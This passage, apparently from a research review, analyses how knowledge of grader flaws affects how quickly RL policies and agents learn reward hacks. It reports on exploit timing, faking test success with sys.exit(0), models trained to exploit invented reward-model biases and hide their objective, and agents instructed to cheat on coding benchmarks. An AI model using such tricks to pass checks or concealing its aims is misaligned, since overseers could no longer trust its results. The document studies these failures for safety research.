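The reply fails for searchers that don't depend on a policy's habits. A person who knows about the triple-space flaw can add the spaces to every answer with one line of code. Christian and colleagues used an automatic search that swaps tokens to raise the reward, and it soon produced text unlike ordinary language. One of their models scored "LOVE" at about 4.6 as the greatest thing ever, but at about 9.0 when the search put asterisks around it. Asterisks mark bold text in markdown, so the higher score could reflect a familiar bias toward formatting, in an unusual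 setting. A longer search on a similar question produced an answer that scored 9.7 and included the advice "Keep it imperfections beautiful".

Unlisted failures can occur in normal-looking text. Pathmanathan and Huang considered only tokens that were likely under the policy, and they still found fluent answers that the reward model scored wrongly. The bad answers with high scores, however, came from a policy that had learned to write badly on purpose, and an ordinary policy might seldom produce them.

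## How prior knowledge sets the time to the first exploit

A list of familiar flaws can save a searcher time even if it omits many of the flaws that graders have. The time saved depends on how often the listed flaws are present and on who is searching. A person can try a listed trick immediately, while a model in training has to produce it by chance and be rewarded for it often enough to start using it consistently.

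### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a searcher tries one kind of flaw after another until one works. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, analysed the same problem for a codebreaker who tests secret keys one at a time. The best strategy is to start with the most probable key and work down. If p(i) is the probability that the i-th guess is the right one, the expected number of guesses is the sum of i times p(i):

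E = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + …

Suppose a grader has exactly one of 1,000 possible kinds of flaw. Ten familiar kinds have a probability of 8% each, or 80% in total. The other 990 share the remaining 20%, or about 0.02% each.

| Order of tries | Average number of tries | Median | Chance of success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500.5 | 500 | 1% |
| Familiar kinds first | 105.5 | 7 | 80% |
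| Familiar kinds last | 895.5 | 994 | 0.2% |

If the searcher tries the familiar kinds of flaw first, the search takes 5.5 tries on average when the flaw is familiar and 505.5 when it isn't, so the overall average is 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 505.5 = 105.5. The median falls from 500 to 7, but the average falls only to about a fifth of what it was. The unfamiliar kinds account for 101 of the 105.5 tries. Even a searcher who could spot a familiar flaw instantly would need about 100 tries on average.

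Massey proved that the average number of guesses can be arbitrarily large even when there is almost no uncertainty about the answer. For example, if the first guess is right 99.98% of the time and the remaining 0.02% is spread evenly over 999,999 other possibilities, the average is still 101 guesses.

Real passwords behave this way too. Bonneau notes in *The science of guessing* that more than twenty of the gaming site RockYou's approximately 32 million users seem to have chosen long random strings. Those few passwords raise the average number of guesses for the whole site to at least 2^106, a 32-digit number, even though many of the others are easy to guess.

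Bonneau therefore recommends measures that let the attacker give up on difficult cases. In the example, a searcher who makes at most ten tries per grader, starting with familiar kinds of flaw, uses 6.4 tries on average and succeeds 80% of the time, or 8 tries per exploit found. A searcher with the same limit who tries flaws in random order needs about 1,000 tries per exploit. So a list of familiar flaws helps much more when breaking any grader is enough than when the searcher has to break a particular one or a developer has to find the flaw in every one.

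The list would help less against a grader with many exploitable flaws than it does in the example. If 20 of the 1,000 kinds worked instead of one, trying them in random order would find an exploit in about 48 tries on average. BenchJack reported an average of 22 flaws per benchmark across the ten it audited, so a searcher may not need much guidance to break some of them.

### The cost of a wrong prior

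*A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Mismatched Guesswork* (Mariona, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for how many extra guesses a searcher makes, on average, by trying less likely possibilities before more likely ones. The number is the sum, over every pair tried in the wrong order, of the difference between their true probabilities.

In the example, moving one familiar kind behind all 990 rare ones adds 990 × (8% − 0.02%), or 79 tries, to the average. Moving all ten adds 790, which raises the average from 105.5 to 895.5. Moving five adds 395 and brings the average to 500.5, the same as for random order.

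Wrongly ruling out a kind delays the first exploit more than being unaware of it. A searcher who knows five of the familiar kinds, and tries the other 995 in random order, needs 303 tries on average. One who knows the same five but leaves the other five familiar kinds until last needs 500.5. An auditor who is sure that reward models score long answers higher, and so never tries a short one, wrongly rules out a kind if the reward model penalises length.

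Small errors in the searcher's probabilities add few tries. Mariona and colleagues show that the resulting wrong order adds at most 2(n − 1)ε tries, where n is the number of possibilities and ε is the largest difference between the searcher's probability and the true probability for any event. With 1,000 possibilities and an ε of 1%, that is at most about 20 extra tries.

Password studies also suggest how well one list works for different targets. Bonneau analysed passwords from almost 70 million Yahoo users and found that an attacker who replaced the best general list with one made for a particular group, such as speakers of one language, would at most double their efficiency. But Bonneau also cites a study in which dictionaries for particular languages, applied to passwords in various languages, varied in efficiency by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A general list works reasonably well across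 groups, but a specialised list can fail badly on the wrong group. Graders may differ more than groups of password users do, since some reward length and others penalise it.

### When a try can fail

So far we have assumed that one try is enough to show whether a grader has a particular kind of flaw. But a try can fail even when the flaw exists, for example because the searcher padded the answer clumsily. *A Review of Minimum Cost* (2025) covers a similar old puzzle, in which an object is hidden in one of several boxes and opening the right box reveals it only some of the time.

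If the searcher knows all the probabilities, the best box to open next is the one with the highest value of

(probability that the object is there) × (chance of seeing it if it is) ÷ (cost of looking)

Suppose a reward model has an 8% chance of having one flaw, and a single test would reveal that flaw, if it exists, one time in ten. It has a 2% chance of having another flaw, which a test would reveal nine times in ten. A test for the first flaw then has a 0.8% chance of finding it, and a test for the second has a 1.8% chance, so if both tests take the same effort, the less likely flaw is the better one to test. After each failed test, the searcher lowers the probability of that flaw and compares again.

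A policy in RL training writes what it already tends to write, without making any such calculation, so those tendencies act as a prior that nobody chose. But what it learns also depends on a product of two probabilities.

### Exposure

A policy can learn an exploit only if it writes the exploit and the grader rewards it. Exposure is therefore the exploit's **propensity** (how often the policy produces it before training against the grader) times its false-positive rate. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

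With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and has an FPR of 0.61 receives 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step on average. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of responses and has an FPR of 0.90 receives 1.2. The policy is therefore rewarded for the first pattern 2.7 times as often, even though an audit of the judge alone would flag the second for its higher FPR.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first. Before RL, they fine-tuned a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the 14 known judge-fooling patterns.

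The researchers split the patterns into three groups and planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group. They rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that each pattern appeared at every dose. This separated a pattern's propensity from its FPR, because the judge stayed the same while the policy's behavior changed.

There were 36 main runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges:

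- 24 runs paired four judges with hard problems and with easy ones, using all three versions of the policy.
- Nine runs used three further judges, on hard problems only, to test whether the predictions carried over.
- Three control runs used policies with no planted patterns.

In every run, the judge's verdict was the only reward. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 held-out problems twice. Exploitation counted as started once wrong answers that followed a pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

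Exploitation started in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest FPR in only six of these runs, the highest propensity in only two, and neither in five.

The team then ran ten more experiments and recorded its predictions before each one. Six used policies with only two planted patterns, which together replaced 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one pattern first, while either FPR or propensity predicted the other. The remaining four experiments repeated earlier runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. The table shows how often each measure predicted the first exploit correctly.

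| Runs | Exposure | FPR alone | Propensity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs with exploitation | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Two planted patterns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| One pattern blocked | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The last two rows are a hard test for FPR and propensity, because the team picked cases in which exposure gave a different prediction from at least one of them. The 12 main runs also started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not independent confirmations. Still, exposure predicted correctly for all nine starting policies in the main and two-pattern runs, while FPR alone did so for two and propensity alone for four.

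FPR did much better at predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher FPR 93.7% of the time. The design may partly explain this, because the planted doses differed by a factor of about 13, while the FPRs ranged from zero to around 90%. Natural habits can differ in frequency by factors of thousands, so propensity might matter more for them than it did here.

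Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would start. Lyu and colleagues fitted a formula to the first exploits in the main runs, which amounts to

step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

where exposure is in rewarded responses per step. An exposure of 2 gives step 138, and an exposure of 10 gives step 26. Anything that doubles a policy's propensity for a working pattern should therefore roughly halve the wait. Patterns had usually earned a few hundred rewards (234 to 804) by the time exploitation started. In the two-pattern runs it started at step 40 to 60, somewhat earlier than the formula predicted but within the range that the team had recorded in advance.

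Someone planning a training run could make the same check in advance. The researchers measured each starting policy's propensities by sampling 4,000 responses from it, about 5% as many as a run generates.

### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

Problems counted as hard if the original policy had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved them five to seven times. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to develop.

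The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, since early in training they accepted 14.7% of the pattern responses on both sets. The difference comes from the way GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group. With pass/fail rewards and groups of eight, an accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, for an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% of responses to easy problems, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. Each successful exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as hard on the hard problems.

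Failed exploits also matter, because GRPO discourages responses that score below the group's average. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. A pattern with an FPR of 0.61 does far better than the average response to a hard problem, which the judge accepts about 21% of the time. On easy problems the average is about 64%, so the same pattern does slightly worse than an ordinary answer and training should make it rarer. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the raw FPR with a measure of the pattern's margin over the average, the score separated exploited from unexploited patterns a little better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%).

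Dividing by the group's spread adds to the effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this step gives extra weight to problems a policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Some versions of GRPO leave the step out, but Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit would still get about twice the advantage on hard problems.

### When another exploit takes over

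The first exploit to take hold isn't always the one the policy ends up with. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. The same run can therefore look quite different at step 60 than at the end.

Six runs across all the experiments had a second exploit of this sort, and in every case the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. Early in a run, most of the group consists of failed attempts at the problem, so even a mediocre exploit scores above the average. Once that exploit fills most of the group, the average rises towards the exploit's acceptance rate. If this rate is 61%, a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time has a clear advantage, provided the policy still writes it occasionally. In one run, the pattern with the higher FPR had already disappeared from the policy's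 output, and the first exploit remained.

So propensity matters a lot at the start, and after that the outcome depends more on which answer earns more reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies this later stage in a setting where the exploit is common from the start. A model has to say whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" earns a reward b, which the grader gives without checking. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. If it finds such an input with probability p, then on a buggy program the honest answer earns p × r on average, while falsely answering "correct" always earns b.

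The model should therefore stay honest if pr/b is greater than 1, and no run above that threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. The researchers tested this on code, on logic puzzles with the same structure, and on maths problems with a reward for saying "I don't know".

Below the line, a model can still end up mostly honest if it improves quickly enough. In four logic-puzzle runs with pr/b at 0.95, honesty first fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the model had got better at supplying valid evidence. In a control, the grader rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate, so improvement did not increase the reward. All four control runs collapsed into bluffing. Raising the reward for honesty also has risks. When pr/b was 3, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

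### Habits that are rare to begin with

Lyu and colleagues planted the habits themselves, which is the main weakness of their evidence. In the main runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the control runs without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. They also tested only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The detectors could recognise only the 14 known patterns, and a larger policy might find others.

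A policy can produce an unplanted habit without learning it. In another run without planted patterns, the policy wrote a known pattern only five times in 76,800 responses. It may have earned rewards for some of these, but far too few to matter. Even if the judge had accepted all five, natural exposure would have been below 0.03 rewards a step. The timing formula would then predict that exploitation starts after more than 10,000 steps, though this extrapolates well beyond the data.

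Longer or more aggressive training might lead a model to its first exploit. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus whenever a story contained a particular word. The table shows how quickly each word spread through the stories when it was the only one that earned the bonus.

| Word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
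|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (48% at step 100) |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but even "Tuesday" reached nearly half the stories. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only delays an exploit, because training will eventually amplify any exploit that the policy sometimes produces. The data don't support such a broad claim. All the starting shares are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" probably appeared in just one of 640 stories at first, which is still more than ten times as often as the natural patterns in Lyu and colleagues' policy. Prime Intellect's policy also received the bonus every time it used the rewarded word, and the learning rate was 100 times higher.

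Much rarer behaviour is difficult to measure. EleutherAI tried a shortcut with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model it was gradually fine-tuning on coding exploits. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that led towards an exploit, counted how often one followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to begin that way by itself. In principle, this gives the true rate with far fewer samples than waiting for exploits to occur on their own.

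The estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of about 3 in a billion, but about 10,000 ordinary attempts produced two exploits. Most early exploits came from innocent-looking reasoning that happened to end in code that fooled the checker, so the method missed the usual way they arose by starting the model off with thoughts of cheating. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits the model would later learn. But the test mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data, which is much easier than predicting what a single RL run will do.

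### The same flaw at different speeds

Training settings and the task can greatly change when a policy first exploits the same flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased an LLM judge toward one feature at a time, such as certain words or self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B against it. In six of eight combinations of feature and task, the policy learned to exploit the judge, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it never did, which the researchers attribute to the features being rare in those tasks.

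A preference for certain words led to exploitation at step 116 on an instruction-following task but only at step 460 on health questions. Before exploitation began, good answers on the instruction-following task were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the words, so training on the real task also made the words more common. On health questions, good answers were less likely to contain them. The other features mostly followed the same pattern, though six cases are too few to establish it.

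Task difficulty has a similar effect. In another Prime Intellect experiment, the hidden bonus was for the word "silver", and the visible task was to write a short text that met certain rules. "Silver" appeared in half of all responses by step 38 when the model had to meet every rule, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps when there was a single rule that the model already met, and 77 when the model got partial credit for seven rules and could gradually improve. Progress on the visible task seems to slow an exploit by competing with it for influence over the policy.

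An easy task prevented exploitation for Lyu and colleagues but not here, probably because the bonus for "silver" was added to the task reward, so a good answer with the word always scored higher than an equally good one without it. Lyu and colleagues' judges gave a pass or a fail, so an exploit could earn no more than a correct answer. Easy problems probably prevent exploitation only when the reward is pass/fail.

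In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when hacking would begin across many training recipes, which are combinations of model, learning rate, number of responses per problem and order of problems. They collected 325 RL runs on coding problems with one of two loopholes. In one, the model could write its own test function, which the grader would then run. In the other, the grader accepted any program that passed the examples shown in the task. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks.

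The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point, and the same policy could reach it early or late depending on the training recipe. Sampling more responses per problem tended to bring the onset forward, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct answers compete with the hacks.

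Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the model's internal workings. For each coding problem it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or neither. At every simulated step it does the following:

1. It picks problems in the order that the recipe specifies and draws random responses according to the stored probabilities.
2. It scores each response against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
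3. It adjusts the probabilities for all the problems, because a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others.

Deng and colleagues set the size of these adjustments by fitting the simulator to ten real runs of Qwen3-0.6B. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes with the larger Qwen3-4B, using only that model's behaviour before training. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual rankings of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs to predict five other runs of the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5%, so the onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe.

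The 11.3% average error makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is, because it includes one recipe, with a lower learning rate, for which the simulator and the real runs both had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because hacking never became dominant there, and the researchers assign such runs the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still about half that of the real runs.

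These results are compatible with Lyu and colleagues' because the two studies make different comparisons. Exposure predicts which of several patterns will take hold first within one run, where all the patterns share the same learning rate, problems and judge. Anything that speeds up or slows down learning should affect them all, so the pattern that is rewarded fastest usually takes hold first. SimHack compares different runs, in which an equally common hack can spread at very different speeds.

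Lyu and colleagues' runs show the same limit. A pattern with an exposure of 3.3 took hold by step 60 on hard problems, while patterns with nearly three times that exposure never took hold on easy ones. The starting hacking rate in SimHack is also a cruder measure than exposure, since it includes some attempts that earn no reward for the hack. The threshold for onset is also much higher, so the recipe has more time to affect the result.

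A searcher can also acquire a prior from small trial runs, as well as from lists of known flaws and experiments that give it information directly. The ten small runs together used about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orders for the problems, and in real training the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. But the simulator can only apply what it has learned about a known loophole on a known set of problems. If the larger model found a hack that the detector didn't recognise, SimHack would count it as an ordinary response.

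## Experiments with informed searchers

In theory, a searcher who tries familiar flaws first should find most exploits much sooner. This is hard to measure in practice, because a searcher's success depends on three things:

- *Knowledge*: having some idea which flaws the grader is likely to have.
- *Ability*: being able to turn that idea into work that passes.
- *Willingness*: trying to exploit the grader at all.

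Suppose an agent tries to cheat in 2% of its runs. It thinks of a workable trick in half of those runs, and then carries it out correctly 80% of the time. It therefore succeeds in 0.8% of all runs (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8). Giving it a perfect list of flaws would double that to 1.6%, an increase an experimenter could easily miss. If the agent always tried to cheat, the same list would raise its success rate from 40% to 80%. An experiment that tests the effect of knowledge therefore has to hold willingness and ability fixed.

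### Writers against an essay grader

ETS, the organisation behind the GRE admissions test, built a program called e-rater to score essays. In an early test, described in *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited experts to fool it. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a summary of the study.

The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. They received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it detected. For each of two essay questions, the team asked them to write one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what the writers intended, also scored the essays from 1 to 6, and the team used the average of their scores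 as the deserved score.

The writers submitted 63 essays and made a prediction for 54 of them. The table shows how far e-rater's score differed from the readers' average in the direction the writer predicted.

| Error in the predicted direction | Essays meant to score too high | Essays meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Three points or more | 3 | 0 |
| Two to three points | 5 | 3 |
| One to one and a half points | 12 | 3 |
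| Half a point | 6 | 4 |
| None | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 30 | 24 |

The writers were right about 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high (87%) but only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low (42%). A half-point error means little, since the two readers gave different scores to about half of the essays. Not counting half-point errors, the writers succeeded with 20 of the 30 and 6 of the 24.

The largest errors came from essays that repeated the same set of paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a few key words changed and the sentences reordered. According to *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), the winning essay contained the same paragraph 37 times. NCTE, the US association of English teachers, notes that some essays with repeated paragraphs got the top score of 6 from e-rater and very low scores from human readers. Someone who knew that graders tend to overrate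 length might have guessed this trick without a description of e-rater. Later ETS research also suggested that e-rater overvalued long essays.

The experts' essays caused far more scoring errors than ordinary test-takers' essays did. In a companion study with about 1,700 prospective graduate students, e-rater came within a point of the human readers 93% of the time, and the readers came within a point of each other 99% of the time. On the experts' essays, these figures fell to about 65% and 92%. Part of the drop must come from essays that were hard for anyone to grade, but e-rater's agreement with the readers fell much further than the readers' agreement with each other.

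Nobody can tell how much the description helped, because every writer received it. Some of the apparent successes also may not have depended on a trick. At the time, e-rater seldom gave very high or very low scores, so an essay that readers considered terrible would tend to score too high anyway.

ETS later added flags that send essays with this sort of repetition straight to human readers. For the GRE, it also kept inflated e-rater scores from counting by using e-rater only to check the score a human reader gives. If the two disagree, a second person reads the essay, and the final score comes entirely from the human readers.

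### A stronger attacker and a look at the real fix

Models make it easier to vary one thing at a time. Rajan repeated the attack on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both models got the same instruction to cheat and the same excerpt from the gold patch, with a label saying that the exploit must not be this fix. In a third condition, Rajan removed the excerpt.

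A passing patch counts as an exploit in the table if it behaves differently from the gold patch. The last column includes only differences on inputs that the issue describes. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks with an exploit that differs on a described input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, with excerpt | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
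| Sonnet 5.5, with excerpt | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without excerpt | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

With the same prompt, the newer model found exploits on more than twice as many tasks. Its three runs found exploits on 28, 29 and 28 tasks, but on 35 different tasks in total, so a single run of even a strong attacker misses exploits that another run would find.

An attacker trying to avoid the real fix does better after seeing an excerpt of it, because otherwise it can write the fix by accident. Without the excerpt, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches were the gold patch with trivial differences, compared with 6 of 141 with the excerpt. The model labelled one of these supposed exploits a "minimal true fix". When a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one. Rajan adds that the model may have memorised some of the fixes, since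 the benchmark is public.

Accidental fixes explain only part of the drop from 57.8% to 32.0%, because the attacker also passed the tests on fewer tasks without the excerpt. With the excerpt, about 89% of the tasks it passed had an exploit. If that share had stayed the same without the excerpt, about 43% of all tasks would have had an exploit. So a little over half of the drop comes from passing fewer tasks, and the rest comes from accidental fixes. The excerpt probably makes the tests easier to pass because some of them depend on the original developer's particular choices.

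The excerpt contains information about the target, not about the usual flaws of graders. An RL policy wouldn't see the excerpt, so 32.0% is the better guide to what a model like Sonnet 5.5 might find in training.

The jump from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5 may reflect more than ability. A newer model has probably also read more about how models cheat on tests, so it may start with a better prior as well as better programming skills. Comparing two models can't separate these explanations.

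### Reading about invented flaws

Researchers can control what a model knows by teaching it about flaws that don't exist. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 biases of reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and a preference for travel advice that recommends bottled water, even where the tap water is safe.

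The team then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, on 522,670 documents about a fictional Oxford study of these biases. A language model had written the documents, which included paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. The training raised the average probability that Haiku gave to the correct answers on multiple-choice questions about the documents from 42% to 90%.

Two further rounds of training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases:

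1. *Fine-tuning.* The team told a model that had read the documents to maximise its score from a reward model. It then removed this instruction from the transcripts and trained the model on the answers.
2. *RL.* For 100 steps, the model earned a reward whenever its answer exploited one of the 47 biases.

The team held out the other five biases from both rounds, including a preference for Spanish answers that contain a colour word and a preference for poems that end with extra lines about writing the poem.

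The table shows how often the model followed a bias when it had the opportunity. The rates don't start at zero because some ordinary recipes contain chocolate.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After RL | 37% | 45% |

When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents, the model followed the held-out biases only 20% of the time. Neither reading about the biases nor learning to exploit other biases had much effect alone, but the combination more than doubled the rate. The model seems to have learned a general habit of doing whatever reward models rate highly, then applied it to everything it had read about them.

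The set-up understates the effect of the documents alone. The team had put a marker in front of each document to make the model less likely to produce similar text in ordinary use. When the team left the marker out, the documents alone made the model exploit the biases more often.

A few fine-tuning examples also contained held-out biases. These examples can't fully explain the increased exploitation of those biases, because it also rose when the team skipped fine-tuning and used only RL. But that RL run could reward an answer that happened to follow both a trained bias and a held-out one, so it didn't fully separate the held-out biases from training. Two other ways of choosing the five held-out biases gave similar results.

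The finding also holds for a different model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave the same documents to Llama 3.3 70B and replaced RL with training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The model became more likely to exploit both the trained and the held-out biases. Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers alone generalized less well to the held-out biases.

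The habit extended to biases that the model had never read about in training. Marks and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which described a new bias in reward models, such as a preference for the word "riveting", and then asked it about a different article. To rule out the possibility that the model would follow any preference it read about, they also tested articles that attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. Before training, it made almost no difference who had the preference. After training, the model was more likely to follow the preference when it was attributed to reward models. The difference also grew in the models trained without the documents, though by less on average, so part of the increase is unexplained.

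However, these experiments don't show that knowledge helps a searcher find real flaws, because the biases were fictional. The reward in the RL stage came from a program that simulated a biased reward model. The team left out a real reward model because real ones penalise answers that exploit these biases. In ordinary training, a model that believed the documents would have lost reward by acting on them.

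### Auditors who knew what to look for

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide what it was doing, then asked four teams to find out why it behaved strangely. The results give a sense of how much information can speed up a search, although the teams were looking for a hidden cause in a model rather than a flaw in a grader.

Three teams with access to the training data and the model's weights found the documents about reward models after 1.5, 6 and 11 hours. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it had not found the answer after more than 14 hours and 70 hours of combined work. The teams differed in size and experience, so access may not explain the whole gap. In a trial run with an earlier version of the model, a researcher with the same access as two of the successful teams failed after nine hours.

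Keyword searches of the training data show the effect of a good guess more directly. Only one document in 10,000 was about the invented biases. Among documents containing "reward hack", one in seven was relevant, and among those containing "AI model", one in two was. Less obvious guesses did much worse. In a search for "movie" and "recommend", which describes one of the biases, fewer than one in 400 results was relevant.

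The best keywords therefore reduced the reading by a factor of more than 1,000. But the researchers chose them after the fact, and they acknowledge that an auditor who didn't know the answer might not have thought of them.

### Knowing about a flaw and using it

A model may know about a flaw and not exploit it. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether reading about reward hacking changes how often a model does it. They wrote two sets of documents. In one, Claude often hacks its rewards, and in the other it never does. Both sets mention reward hacking about equally often, and neither contains examples of a model hacking its rewards.

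An early version of Claude Haiku hacked in 4.1% of test tasks before it was given either set of documents. The rate rose to 7.2% after the set that describes Claude as a hacker and fell to 2.9% after the other. Since both sets discuss the subject, the difference probably comes from how they portray Claude rather than from their information about graders. In one of the larger models the team tried, however, the pro-hacking documents did not increase hacking. The test is also imprecise, because some of its criteria for a hack, such as pretentious language, can fit an honest answer.

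In a second test, the prompt for each programming task included the grading code, with comments explaining that a submission could overwrite the test. Even so, the model that had read the pro-hacking documents tried this in only 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model that had read neither set. It succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and the other models never did. After more realistic training, attempts fell to zero or close to it.

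In *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text that included documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL. One trick was to call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program with a code that normally means success, so the tests appear to have passed. Although these documents made up only 1% of the text in the stage before RL, the model eventually hacked in more than 99% of cases. In Lyu and colleagues' control runs, policies with no planted patterns learned no exploit in 300 steps. The two studies used very different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that knowing about an exploit makes a model more likely to try it.

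MacDiarmid and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether learning to hack makes a model misbehave in other ways, and they chose their comparisons accordingly:

- *Before RL.* The documents alone did not make the model more misaligned.
- *Information in the prompt.* When the model learned about the hacks from its prompt instead of from documents, hacking still led to broader misalignment.
- *Permission to hack.* One added line in the prompt, which presented hacking as acceptable, reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

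These comparisons show that knowledge of hacks is separate from a tendency to misbehave, but they don't show how many training steps the knowledge saved.

Willingness to cheat also varies widely between finished models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

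GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, so its low rate is unlikely to come from an inability to cheat. A model might also behave better because it recognises a test, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work. Still, the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. In an experiment that left models free to decide whether to cheat, a gap this large could easily hide the effect of a list of flaws.

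### The missing comparison

A direct test would take equally able searchers, give only some of them a list of common flaws, and allow all of them the same number of tries on graders they had never seen. None of the experiments above does this. Every writer in the e-rater study had the same description. Rajan changed the model or the information about the correct fix. Marks and colleagues compared training with and without documents, but the flaws in the documents weren't real. BenchJack doesn't provide this test either, because its agent always had the eight classes of flaw to guide it.

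Zeng and colleagues' attacks on Terminal-Bench come closer, because the same model made them with and without a list of published exploits. On the original benchmark, the list cut attempts per successful hack by about a quarter, from 1.43 to 1.05. The reduction could hardly have been larger, because the benchmark was so easy to hack without the list. Once the graders ran in separate containers, the model needed 3.3 attempts per successful hack without the list and 5.5 with it.

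This is good evidence that a list of specific exploits can help with one grader and hurt with another. It is weaker evidence about a list of general kinds of exploit, such as "the tests probably skip rare special cases". A general list leaves the searcher more work, but it may go out of date more slowly.

In a better experiment, all the searchers would have instructions to look for exploits, so that willingness doesn't differ between groups. A third group would get an equally long list of invented flaws, since any list might help just by encouraging searchers to try more varied things. The experimenters would also check that each supposed exploit really misses the target. Without that check, almost a third of the passing patches that Rajan's attacker wrote without the excerpt would have counted as exploits, even though they were correct fixes.

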